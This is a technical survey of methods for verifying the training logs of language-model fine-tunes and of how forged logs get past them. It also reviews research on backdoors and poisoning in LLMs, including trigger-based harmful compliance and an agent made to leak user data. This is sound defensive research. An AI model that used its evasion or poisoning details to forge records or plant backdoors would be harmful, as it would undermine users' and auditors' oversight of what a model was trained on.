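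Jia and colleagues halved their storage by saving 32-bit weights in the 16-bit format float16, and report that this added very little error. Rounding checkpoints this way is riskier in a full fine-tune, especially with bfloat16. For weights near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Ten AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 normally move a weight by no more than about 0.0001, so rounding could hide most of the changes to the weights in that segment. Float16 numbers are eight times closer together in this range, but rounding to them would still rule out a bitwise match.

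Saving checkpoints less often also makes the log smaller. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the full fine-tune needs 2.2 TB, but each segment is five times as long and accumulates more noise. Jin and colleagues avoid this trade-off by publishing hashes for all segment boundaries and storing only some of the checkpoints. When a verifier asks for one that wasn't stored, the trainer rebuilds it from the last stored checkpoint and shows that it matches the hash. This works only if the trainer can repeat those steps bit for bit, so layers without deterministic operations need a stored checkpoint at every boundary.

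### Tests on language models

The 2021 experiments on reproduction error covered only small image classifiers trained from random weights. Two 2026 studies test replaying short segments of language-model fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues require the replay to match bit for bit, while Jin and colleagues allow differences within a tolerance.

In the exact replays by Xia and colleagues, one checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model's adapter took up 60.6 MB, which fits about 5 million trainable weights at 12 bytes each. Loading it took about 0.1 seconds when the file was already in memory, and repeating a step took about 3.5 seconds, so nearly all of the verifier's time went into the training steps themselves. They used measured speeds to estimate how the spacing of checkpoints affects both sides, for a 200-step run in which the verifier checks ten steps:

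| Steps between checkpoints | Trainer's time spent saving | Verifier's replay time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 35 seconds |
| 5 | 1.0% | 96 seconds |
| 20 | 0.2% | 297 seconds |

They chose five steps. Hashing the training state and recording the results added less than 1% to the training time. Deterministic operations added 13% for texts of 512 tokens and 50% for texts of 2,048 tokens on the 7-billion-weight model. The verifier also needed the same type of GPU and the same software.

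Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and other models on GPUs and repeated segments on CPUs, so the check itself did not require matching hardware. To fit the work into limited memory, they also divided the model by layers, so a block might cover four layers for eight steps. The trainer saves the values that pass between blocks. In bfloat16, the error in the recomputed weights increased with the number of steps and layers in a block, but it was orders of magnitude smaller than the weight changes that their test attacks needed. This is encouraging for a verifier without the publisher's hardware, at least over a few steps.

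For Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of that size, recording slowed training by 21% and used 146 GB for every 2,048 examples, and checking one block took 48 seconds. If the 40,000 conversations in the manifest are similar in length to those examples, recording them would take about 2.9 TB. Longer blocks of 16 steps reduced the slowdown to 18% and the storage to 131 GB, but each check took 76 seconds.

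## How forged training logs pass, and what stops them

A forged log passes the verifier's check even though the training it describes did not take place. Someone who stole a model may forge a log to claim ownership, and a contractor may forge one to be paid for training that never ran. A publisher who trained on undeclared data may want a log that shows only the declared data. The publisher's forgery is the hardest to catch because the publisher, unlike the thief and the contractor, is not trying to avoid work and has done all of it and more.

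### A tolerance wider than an honest update

As the previous section showed, a verifier using a fixed tolerance $\delta$ larger than a segment's update will accept a log whose weights do not move in that segment. This can happen even if the verifier sets $\delta$ carefully, because honest updates vary in size and usually shrink as the learning rate falls. A $\delta$ large enough to allow for the noisiest segment can therefore exceed an honest update in another segment.

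Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to report an attack of this kind. They claimed that someone with only the final weights and the training data could produce a passing log with less computation than training takes. The attacker must also be able to modify the data, which the original protocol allowed.

Fang and colleagues found that these results depended on loose settings. On one dataset of small images, Zhang and colleagues had placed checkpoints 100 steps apart and set the normalized tolerance to 0.1. When Fang and colleagues reduced both numbers by a factor of ten, the attack stopped working. An attacker cannot count on such loose settings when the verifier chooses the checkpoint spacing. Another of the proposed attacks failed for both groups.

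Fang and colleagues forged logs without any training, and the errors stayed far below a tolerance of 0.008 even when the verifier re-ran every segment. Checking more segments does not help if every forged segment falls within the tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, reports a similar result for chains of language-model calls. With a fixed threshold, 27 of 29 fabricated outputs passed, even though the verifier took the median of five re-runs. With a threshold calculated separately for each execution, the verifier caught 19 of the 29, compared with nine for the best fixed threshold that rejected no honest output.

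Lowering $\delta$ for the whole run would reject honest segments that happen to be noisy. Fang and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the update. If $g$ is the logged update of a segment and $g'$ the one the verifier recomputes, the segment passes only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \,\min\big(\lVert g \rVert,\, \lVert g' \rVert\big).$$

An update close to zero now gets a tolerance close to zero. The rule also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference $g - g'$ is the shortest side of the triangle it forms with $g$ and $g'$, so the angle between the updates is less than 60 degrees. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is less than 6 degrees. In tests, $\alpha = 1$ was enough to reject both known kinds of forgery. An honest model trained with a hundredth of the usual learning rate still passed in all five runs.

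For a fine-tune, $\alpha$ should be much smaller than 1, since an update 50 degrees off course hardly confirms the declared data. Even a small $\alpha$ does not limit the total error well. In the earlier fine-tune with an update of norm 2 and 100 segments, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 permits errors that add up to at most 0.2 if all the segments move in the same direction. If the segments move at right angles to one another, the permitted errors can add up to 2, as much as the whole update. (These totals ignore how earlier errors affect later steps.) A verifier with enough compute should therefore also do one uninterrupted re-run from the base, which does not reset the error at each checkpoint. Bitwise comparison avoids the problem because it allows no error in any segment.

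Nobody has proved that any particular tolerance is the best one. Fang and colleagues show that, for each step, there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest updates, but their proof does not give its value. They also leave open whether a forger could get past even the best rule. If forged errors are as small as honest ones, no tolerance can separate them.

The verifier can also compare the log with the training recipe declared in the model card. If a forger uses a learning rate so small that the updates make almost no change to the weights, that rate appears in the log and contradicts the model card. The verifier should then reject the log as evidence for the claim, even if every step reproduces.

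### Segments that nobody will check

A verifier who repeats only some of the segments has to choose them in a way the trainer can't predict. The original rule, to check the largest updates in each epoch, fails because the trainer controls how large the logged updates are. Fang and colleagues built logs in which the five largest updates in each epoch always came from genuine segments, so a verifier who checked those five never reached the invalid ones. Checking only some segments is safe only if an error anywhere in the log also shows up in one of them. Fang and colleagues know of no way to find such a set smaller than the whole log.

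Random selection solves this, provided that the trainer commits to the whole log first:

1. The trainer hashes each segment's starting checkpoint, batch list and final weights. A program then hashes these hashes together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
2. The trainer publishes the root.
3. The verifier draws segments with a random number that did not exist before the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain.
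4. The trainer hands over the drawn segments, with the few hashes that connect each of them to the root. The verifier checks that they lead to the published root and then repeats the training.

The trainer does not know in advance which segments will be drawn, and cannot alter a segment after the draw because that would change the root. The proof of membership is also small. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the fine-tune in the manifest would have 125 segments, and seven hashes would connect any one of them to the root.

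Suppose the trainer fabricated a share $s$ of the segments, and a fabricated segment always fails when checked. Each draw then picks a genuine segment with a probability of at most $1-s$, so the log passes $k$ draws with a probability of at most

$$(1-s)^k.$$

*SciCheck* tested this with ten draws on three types of small network, each with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. None was a language model.

| Fabricated share of the run | Highest expected pass rate | Measured pass rate |
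|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier's ten draws missed every fabricated segment. That should happen in about 30% of runs for a log of this length, so most of the excess looks like chance. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment. The trainer had genuinely computed 35 of its 50 steps, so the error was only 0.58 of the segment's movement, below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was so loose because the classifier's GPU operations did not give the same bits each time.

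The formula also gives the number of draws a verifier needs. If 10% of a log is fabricated, the verifier needs 29 draws to have at least a 95% chance of catching it, because 29 is the smallest $k$ for which $0.9^k \le 0.05$.

Checking the statistics that the trainer reports, such as the size of the gradient at each step, cannot replace re-running segments of the training. *SciCheck* compared three programs that look for anomalies in these statistics. They rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forger had filled the gaps in the record with slightly altered statistics from genuine steps, which left few anomalies to detect.

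The pass-rate formula holds only if the verifier keeps the draws secret until the trainer has committed the entire run. *SciCheck* proposes a root for each epoch, after which the trainer may delete the checkpoints that the verifier did not draw. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier announces draws during training and their total is fixed at ten, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest. The verifier would prevent this by deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, with the same probability each time. For an adapter, whose checkpoints are small, it is simpler for the publisher to keep them all until the run ends.

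The segments also have to form one continuous run. Otherwise a publisher could log a clean run and release a different model. Besides checking the first and last checkpoints, the verifier should confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended. With AdamW, this comparison has to include the optimizer's running averages, or someone could change them between segments. The verifier can make all of these comparisons for the whole log using the published hashes, without repeating any training. *SciCheck* leaves this check to a future version, and it did not test logs forged to pass re-execution.

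### Proving effort and proving that nothing was added

Now suppose a log has 100 segments, the publisher altered one of them, and the verifier draws ten. The chance that the altered segment is among them is

$$\frac{10}{100} = 10\%.$$

If one of 100 training segments has been altered and the verifier re-runs ten chosen at random, it will miss the alteration nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of detection to 95% requires re-running 95 segments, which is nearly all of the training. For the runs in *SciCheck*, checking ten segments would have had a 1.5–12% chance of catching a single altered one, depending on the length of the run.

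Sampling works much better against a contractor who wants to avoid the work of training, because skipping more segments raises the chance of getting caught. If the verifier checks ten of the 100 segments at random, a contractor who skipped 50 would escape less than once in 1,000 attempts. One who skipped ten would be caught two times out of three and would save only a tenth of the work.

Tampering does not follow this pattern, because its effect need not grow with the number of altered segments. Ten steps of the fine-tune in the manifest contain 320 examples, far more than a backdoor may need. A publisher who adds them has still done all of the declared training, so the sampled check may correctly confirm that work but provide only weak evidence that nothing was added. A verifier who worries about additions should repeat every segment, which is practical for most adapters.

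It is an open question whether a thief could construct a completely valid log, in which every step is real training, with less compute than the original run. Fang and colleagues tried several approaches on image classifiers. Starting from new random weights, they found no single training example whose update moved the model closer to the stolen one. They also tried artificial data and a modified optimizer, but the weights still ended far from those of the stolen model. They believe no current method can do this with so little compute, though they could not prove it.

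These results may not carry over to fine-tunes. A thief forging a log for a stolen fine-tune would start from the same public base as the owner, which is already close to the target weights. In ownership disputes, the timestamp on the genuine log is probably a better safeguard, if the owner publishes the log's hash before releasing the weights.

### Different data, nearly the same update

A publisher who wants to hide training data can forge a log more easily than a thief can, because the publisher already has the genuine log, with real checkpoints from the base to the released model, and needs to change only the record of the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* for companies that have to remove a person's data from a model. Such a company could leave the model unchanged and present a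 log in which other examples replace the ones it was supposed to delete.

This is possible because an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose all examples come from the same source, their gradients have mean $\mu$, and the variances of all the gradient's entries add up to $\sigma^2$. For a batch of $b$ examples with average gradient $\bar g$,

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

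In a very large batch, the average is almost certainly close to $\mu$, so two such batches give nearly the same update even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a log can list examples the trainer never used and still pass at any tolerance above zero.

The theorem's bound is weak for batches of ordinary size. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is 1% for 10,000 examples and 10% for 1,000. It exceeds 100% for the manifest's batches of 32 examples, so it rules nothing out for them.

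Thudi and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They found substitute batches with errors below $10^{-4}$, and around $10^{-6}$ for large batches. They conclude that a plausible log cannot prove that certain data was not used in training, so an auditor has to examine the training process itself.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the same weakness to let a model's owner deny that a particular record was in the training data. They could produce passing logs for at least 98.8% of the images in the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for images unlike the rest of the data, and they proved that it must fail in such cases for linear models. This limitation should help a verifier who is looking for a backdoor, since examples with an odd trigger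 and an odd answer probably have few good substitutes in the declared data.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the earlier studies never compared their forging errors with the noise in honest re-runs. They measured both on four small networks, including a language classifier with about 660,000 weights. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the noise would easily notice errors of either size.

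The exception was bfloat16 training with a single example replaced in a batch of 100, where the error was at most about ten times the honest noise and sometimes no larger than it. Swapping one example for another is almost undetectable if the model has already learned both well, because their gradients are very small. An example with a high loss is hard to replace.

Fine-tuning often uses bfloat16, so the exception in this result could arise in practice. But a one-epoch run uses each example only once and computes its loss before training on it, when the loss of an unusual example is likely to be high.

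The verifier also has to measure the noise between the trainer's type of GPU and their own. For the digit network, Suliman and colleagues found that repeating an honest step gave errors of about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of GPU and $10^{-7}$ on a different type. Deterministic settings reduced the error to exactly zero on the same type but raised it to $10^{-6}$ between types. A verifier who calibrates only on their own GPU could therefore reject an honest trainer who used a different type.

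A verifier who has the original hardware, software and seeds can insist on a bitwise match, meaning zero error. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) give conditions that a verifier can check on a checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples can produce that training step exactly. They held at every checkpoint the team sampled. Suliman and colleagues object that the analysis covers only existing methods of forging, and that demanding zero error is unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable.

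Suliman and colleagues therefore looked at exact forgery more generally. For simple networks, finding a different batch that gives the same gradient means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Nearly all solutions are useless to a forger, because a picture needs whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255 and a valid label. They suspect that finding a usable solution is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a similar restriction should apply to language models.

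Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion from geometry. They consider all possible data points with $d$ dimensions and ask what volume of them imitates a given gradient to within $\varepsilon$. Under some smoothness assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ is a number smaller than $d$ that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 10, for example, reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 reduces the volume by a factor of ten billion. A randomly chosen example will therefore almost never work, and the researchers expect forged examples to look so unnatural that statistical tests could find them. That seems too optimistic for forgeries like those of Thudi and colleagues, which use ordinary examples from the same dataset. A forger also searches deliberately, so the rarity of suitable examples makes the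 search harder without ruling out success.

A more direct remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing which examples go into each batch. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that a trainer who controls this choice can still commit this kind of forgery, even with a cryptographic proof that every step was computed correctly. They make the choice depend on random numbers that anyone can verify and the trainer cannot influence.

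A published fine-tune's recipe can provide much of this protection. The shuffle seed and the sampler determine which rows belong to each batch, so the verifier can compute the batches and reject a log that lists different ones. The publisher could still change the contents of the rows after training to fit the checkpoints. To rule this out, the publisher has to publish the dataset's hash before training starts.

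Near-duplicates remain a problem. If the declared data contains an almost exact copy of an undeclared example, the two give almost the same gradient in any batch. Wang and colleagues propose a test that flags such pairs. In a copyright or privacy dispute, it matters which copy the publisher used. It matters less to a user worried about hidden behavior, because if the updates are exactly equal, the declared data would have produced the same weights. If they are only nearly equal, the undeclared example can still change the weights by an amount within the tolerance.

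## Evidence produced while the fine-tune is running

Repeating every segment of a log takes too much compute for a large fine-tune, and an outsider cannot do it if the publisher keeps the data or the intermediate weights secret. Several recent systems instead make the trainer produce evidence during the run, so the verifier repeats little or none of it. The verifier then has to trust something else, such as a program on the trainer's machine, a protected processor or a second trainer.

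### A recording program on the trainer's machine

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, is a program that runs next to the training code and adds an entry to a chain of records at every step. Each entry contains:

- a sketch, or compact summary, of the weights before and after the step
- a hash of the optimizer state before and after the step
- a hash of the batch, and a separate hash for every stretch of a fixed number of tokens in it

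Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one and a digital signature. The program uses each signing key only once, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain.

The sketch saves time because the program does not have to hash all the weights at every step. Instead, the program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrow random matrix $Q$ and hashes the much smaller product $\theta Q$. If someone changes a row of $\theta$ by $\delta$, the sketch stays the same only if $\delta Q = 0$. Liu and Sharma prove that, when $Q$ has $l$ columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $l+1$ numbers in the row. With 40 columns, for example, an edit to 40 or fewer numbers in a row always changes the sketch, at least in exact arithmetic. They also tried to train a 100-million-weight model toward undeclared behavior using only changes that should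 not affect the sketch, but rounding made every attempt detectable.

After recording a step, the program randomly selects whether to check it, so the trainer cannot predict which steps will be checked. To check a step, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results. The chain begins with a hash of the compiled update program. The system also measures the size of this compiled program, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data in the code.

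The verifier does not repeat any training. It needs only one processor core to read the chain, check the signatures and confirm that each step starts where the last one ended. It then computes the sketch of the published weights and looks for it in the chain. The token hashes can also show whether a particular text, such as a test question, was in the training data, though a reworded copy would have different hashes.

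The largest model tested had 2.02 billion weights and ran on two GPUs. Recording, with checks on 1% of the steps, multiplied training time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. These were pre-training runs, but the method only needs a known starting point, which a public base model provides.

A check rate of 1% is too low for a short fine-tune. Liu and Sharma caught nearly all additions large enough to plant a backdoor, but they spread them evenly over the run, and a forger would concentrate them. If a forger altered ten steps of the fine-tune from the manifest, checking 1% of steps would miss all ten 90% of the time. Checking a quarter of the steps reduces this to about 6% and adds roughly a quarter to the compute, which most publishers of small fine-tunes could afford.

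The larger weakness is that the method relies on a recording program running on a computer the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted the program's signing keys, or made it report checks that never took place, could produce a valid chain for any file. The verifier would not notice, because it doesn't repeat any of the work.

In the theoretical version of the system, a cryptographic proof shows that the recording program itself ran correctly. This is slow, so the practical version uses white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that the person running it should be unable to read its keys or change what it does. Liu and Sharma call this protection an engineering assumption. The program also shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection against tampering there as "best-effort".

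They gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to reverse-engineer the program and forge a record, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit. Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that records are hard to forge, since someone who stood to gain from a forgery could spend far more time on it and use several models. For now, a valid chain is good evidence against mistakes and casual cheating, but a verifier who suspects a determined forger should ask for more evidence.

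### Checks inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running there, so an outsider can rely on results from a machine they don't control. The verifier then trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of scrambled software.

Running the whole training in a TEE would be far too slow. Jin and colleagues tried it with a small image model, and a run that normally takes 7 seconds took 211. Their platform also had only 16 gigabytes of protected memory. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the TEE only to repeat selected blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps.

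AFTUNE is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model. Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model. During training, the provider stores the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. Afterward the customer picks some blocks, and the TEE loads each one, checks the stored values against the hashes and repeats the computation. It returns only the verdict, so the weights never leave the provider.

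The customer can rely on hashes that the provider computed because each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain starts from the base model's hash and the customer's own data, neither of which the provider can change. Any false value must therefore enter at some block, and that block will fail if the customer checks it.

Recording added 11–28% to the training time of Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, depending on the size of the blocks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest blocks raised the overhead to 36%. These figures are for the simplest optimizer. With AdamW, whose running averages also need hashing, the 21% overhead given earlier for Llama rose to 33%, and Qwen3-14B no longer fit in the GPU's memory. Recording added 13–17% to the training time of LoRA fine-tunes of the two models.

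The customer can target the checks at particular layers. Undeclared examples enter the model at its first layers, so Jin and colleagues suggest checking only the blocks that contain those layers. With 32 layers in blocks of four, this takes about an eighth of the work of checking every block. However, it would miss a provider who fed in the declared text but changed the target tokens, because those enter at the last layer. A one-time edit to the weights is harder to find. If the provider altered a fifth of the weights at a single step, checking 30% of all blocks would catch it only about half the time.

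If the publisher of an open model records the same data, the verifier can repeat the blocks on their own computer and does not have to trust a TEE. The TEE is needed only when the weights are secret. Jin and colleagues do not consider attacks on the TEE, and a successful attack would make its results worthless.

### Two trainers and a referee

Instead of using special hardware, a client can pay two parties to run the same training and accept the results if they match. If they don't, a referee has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in 2013 how to do this for ordinary programs. The two runs must have a first step at which both parties started from the same state and ended in different ones, and the referee only has to examine that step.

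Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this to neural networks. Most of them work at Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B. A dispute has two phases:

1. Both parties send the referee hashes of a few checkpoints, evenly spaced over the run. The referee finds the first pair that differs. The parties then repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, this time hashing at shorter intervals, and continue until they have narrowed the dispute down to one step.
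2. Both parties list every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.

Even then, the referee often doesn't have to compute anything. If the parties listed different operations, the referee checks the model's definition to see which is right. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation the parties agreed on. The referee has to carry out the operation only when the parties claim different outputs from the same inputs.

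For the fine-tune in the manifest, 20 checkpoints would divide the 1,250 steps into segments of at most 63. The parties would repeat one segment, then about four steps within it, and finally the disputed step. That is roughly 68 steps, or 5% of the run, and would take about a minute and a half. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources it takes to run the model, and that the operations in question typically fit in a few dozen megabytes. They calculated these figures and did not time any disputes.

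**Why honest parties must agree exactly.** The referee looks for the first difference between hashes, and even nearly equal numbers have unrelated hashes. If two honest parties used ordinary software on different GPUs, rounding differences would change their hashes almost immediately. The search would end at an operation that both had carried out honestly, and the referee would blame at least one of them. If one party cheated 500 steps later, the search would stop before reaching that step. Allowing a tolerance cannot easily fix this, because the referee would have to decide at every step whether a small difference was noise.

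Both parties and the referee therefore use RepOps, the library that fixes the order of every addition. In the largest test, a LoRA fine-tune of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took 126% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch. Two such runs take about 4.5 times as much computing time as one PyTorch run. However, both programs used 32-bit numbers in this test, while most fine-tunes use 16-bit numbers, which is faster.

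The client gets the right result if at least one party is honest. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they return different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other.

This arrangement would suit a dispute between a publisher and a skeptic. At present, a skeptic who repeats a fine-tune and gets a different hash can only report the mismatch, and the publisher can blame the skeptic's setup. If both used exact arithmetic and agreed on a manifest, a third person with an ordinary computer could decide who was right, but would still need access to the training data.

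### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a fine-tune, the developer proves roughly that they know a dataset matching a published commitment, and that running a specified training program on it, starting from the base model with a given hash, produces weights with a given hash. The proof covers every step, so a forger can't hide false steps among ones the verifier doesn't sample. It confirms the equation from the first section almost as firmly as a bitwise match, and the verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the description of the program. But a verifier who can't see the data learns only that some hidden dataset produced the weights, not what is in it.

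In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the correctness of all three parts of a LoRA training step: the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update. They tested the system on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication. To check that $C = AB$ without repeating the multiplication, the proof system turns each matrix into a polynomial over a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime. If $C$ is wrong, the equation between the polynomials fails at almost every point, so checking it at a random point is enough. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes 36 short rounds. With a prime near $2^{255}$, a common size, a false product would pass with probability about $36/2^{255}$.

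Functions such as the exponential cannot be built from a few additions and multiplications, so the prover shows that each value appears in a public table of correct values. Let $s_1, \dots, s_D$ be the secret values and $t_1, \dots, t_N$ the table entries. The verifier picks a random number $\beta$, and the prover shows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j},$$

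where $m_j$ counts how often the prover used entry $t_j$. If some secret value is missing from the table, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Finite fields contain no floating-point numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes the usual remedy, which is to scale every number and round it to an integer. The publisher has to train with this arithmetic, because an ordinary bfloat16 run would produce different weights.

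With LoRA adapters, the base weights stay fixed, so the prover does not have to prove gradients or optimizer updates for them. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the frozen matrices, which limits how much work this saves.

Arun and colleagues say that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. At that rate, proving the 27-minute fine-tune from the manifest would take 4,500 GPU-hours, or about six months on one GPU. They also cite a proving time of about 15 minutes for a single training step of a small network. Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes to prove a single token generated by a 13-billion-weight model, which involves no training.

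*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* gives far lower figures of 16.8 seconds per training step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof. A publisher should not plan around them. The paper names neither the base model nor the proof software, so nobody can connect the times to a real model. The times are also hard to believe for a large model. Four modern GPUs would need about 2.6 seconds to train an 8-billion-weight model on one of the paper's batches of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the proof would take only about six times as long as the training. The paper also describes the proving time per trainable weight as nearly constant, but in its results this time falls by more than a third between rank 4 and rank 16.

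Proofs take less computation if they establish less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving any training steps, and reports generating proofs in under a second. Such a proof might be enough for a hospital that has to show its model is tied to approved records. It does not show how the publisher computed the weights, so it cannot rule out further training on other data.

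### Testing what the model remembers

Testing whether the model shows traces of the declared data takes much less computation. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed such a test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The trainer saves checkpoints and declares which examples were used between them. The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint has overfitted to the data it was just trained on, as Arun and colleagues explain.

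In the fine-tune from the manifest, steps 591 to 600 use examples 18,881 to 19,200 of the shuffled data. At the checkpoint after step 600, the loss on these examples should be noticeably lower than on similar examples the model has not yet seen. If the publisher left them out or replaced them, that difference should be missing. The verifier only has to run examples through the model, which takes much less computing than training and does not require matching hardware.

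The test misses small additions because the verifier only examines declared examples. If the publisher trained on all 40,000 of them and added 320 undeclared ones, the declared examples would still show the expected dips. The verifier could check for the extra examples only by guessing what they were. Liu and Sharma compared this test with their own system and found that the test could not reliably detect added text.

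If a model was published without intermediate checkpoints, a verifier can use a weaker form of the test, which compares how much the loss fell from the base model to the release on the declared data and on similar text from elsewhere. A larger fall on the declared data suggests that the publisher used it. The test gives little evidence about individual examples, and the publisher could also have used a lot of undeclared data.

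### Checkpoints that are already public

Most of these methods rely on records that nobody kept for existing models, but the publisher can repeat the training with a recorder running. In a short test, Liu and Sharma found that their recorder did not change the training loss on the same hardware. If the original run was deterministic, the repeated run should therefore reproduce the published file, and the new record would serve as evidence for it. Otherwise, the publisher can replace the old weights with those from the recorded run.

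| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Reported or estimated cost | Use for a checkpoint already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | That the trainer cannot forge the recording software | Up to 19% more training time | Only if the publisher repeats the run |
| AFTUNE | The chip's manufacturer, unless the publisher shares the recorded weights | 11–36% more training time for language models, plus the blocks checked | Only if the publisher repeats the run |
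| Refereed checking (Verde) | That at least one party is honest | Two runs, each about 2.3 times as long as an ordinary 32-bit run | Good if the original run used exact arithmetic, otherwise none |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the description of the training program | At least 10,000 times the cost of training | None for a model trained in ordinary floating-point arithmetic |
| Memorization test | That the publisher added nothing small | Running examples through the model, without training | Some evidence that the publisher used the declared data |

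## What a match or a mismatch says about hidden behaviour

Every check so far tests where a checkpoint came from, and even a bitwise match doesn't show that it is safe to use. A publisher who puts harmful examples into the declared dataset, trains on them and documents everything accurately will pass, as will an honest publisher who didn't notice that somebody else had put them there.

An auditor of Open-1B can be certain which examples the model saw, but people can't always tell from the examples what a model will learn. Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present therefore seems too strong. They do concede that auditing the model does not remove its biases.

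### Harmful examples in the declared data

A backdoor needs very few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

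The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold for a model that uses tools. With 100 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 clean ones, the model leaked the user's data in 97% of test tasks. With 80 it did so in 1% of tasks, and with 40 it never did.

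If 250 of the manifest's 40,000 conversations were poisoned, a reader who picked 480 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Recognizing a poisoned conversation is harder than coming across one. Boisvert and colleagues ran four language models built to detect unsafe content over the examples they had poisoned directly, and none flagged more than 7.8% of them. The model with that rate also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples from the same benchmark, because the tasks involved addresses and credit cards. One of the four models did better, flagging 69.3%, on poisoned web-browsing examples that also contained the attacker's written instructions to the agent.

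### Order and seeds

A dataset in which every example is harmless can still produce a backdoor if the attacker chooses which examples go into each batch. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) picked genuine examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. Different sets of examples can have nearly the same average gradient, which is also why a forger can list substitute data in a training log. On a small image classifier, the trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% without it, compared with 99% for altered data. Results varied widely between runs, with margins of 13 and 19 points.

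A published recipe makes it much harder for a publisher to choose a data order that imitates training on poisoned data. If a standard sampler derives the order from a seed, the publisher can choose only among seeds, not among arbitrary batches. A publisher who tries 1,000 seeds may well find one with an unusually good test score, but is unlikely to find one that imitates a particular poisoned dataset. The verifier should be more suspicious of a recipe that supplies the order as a file without explaining how the publisher produced it. A publisher can remove the doubt by committing to the dataset first and then taking the seed from a public random number.

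### Traits passed on through generated text

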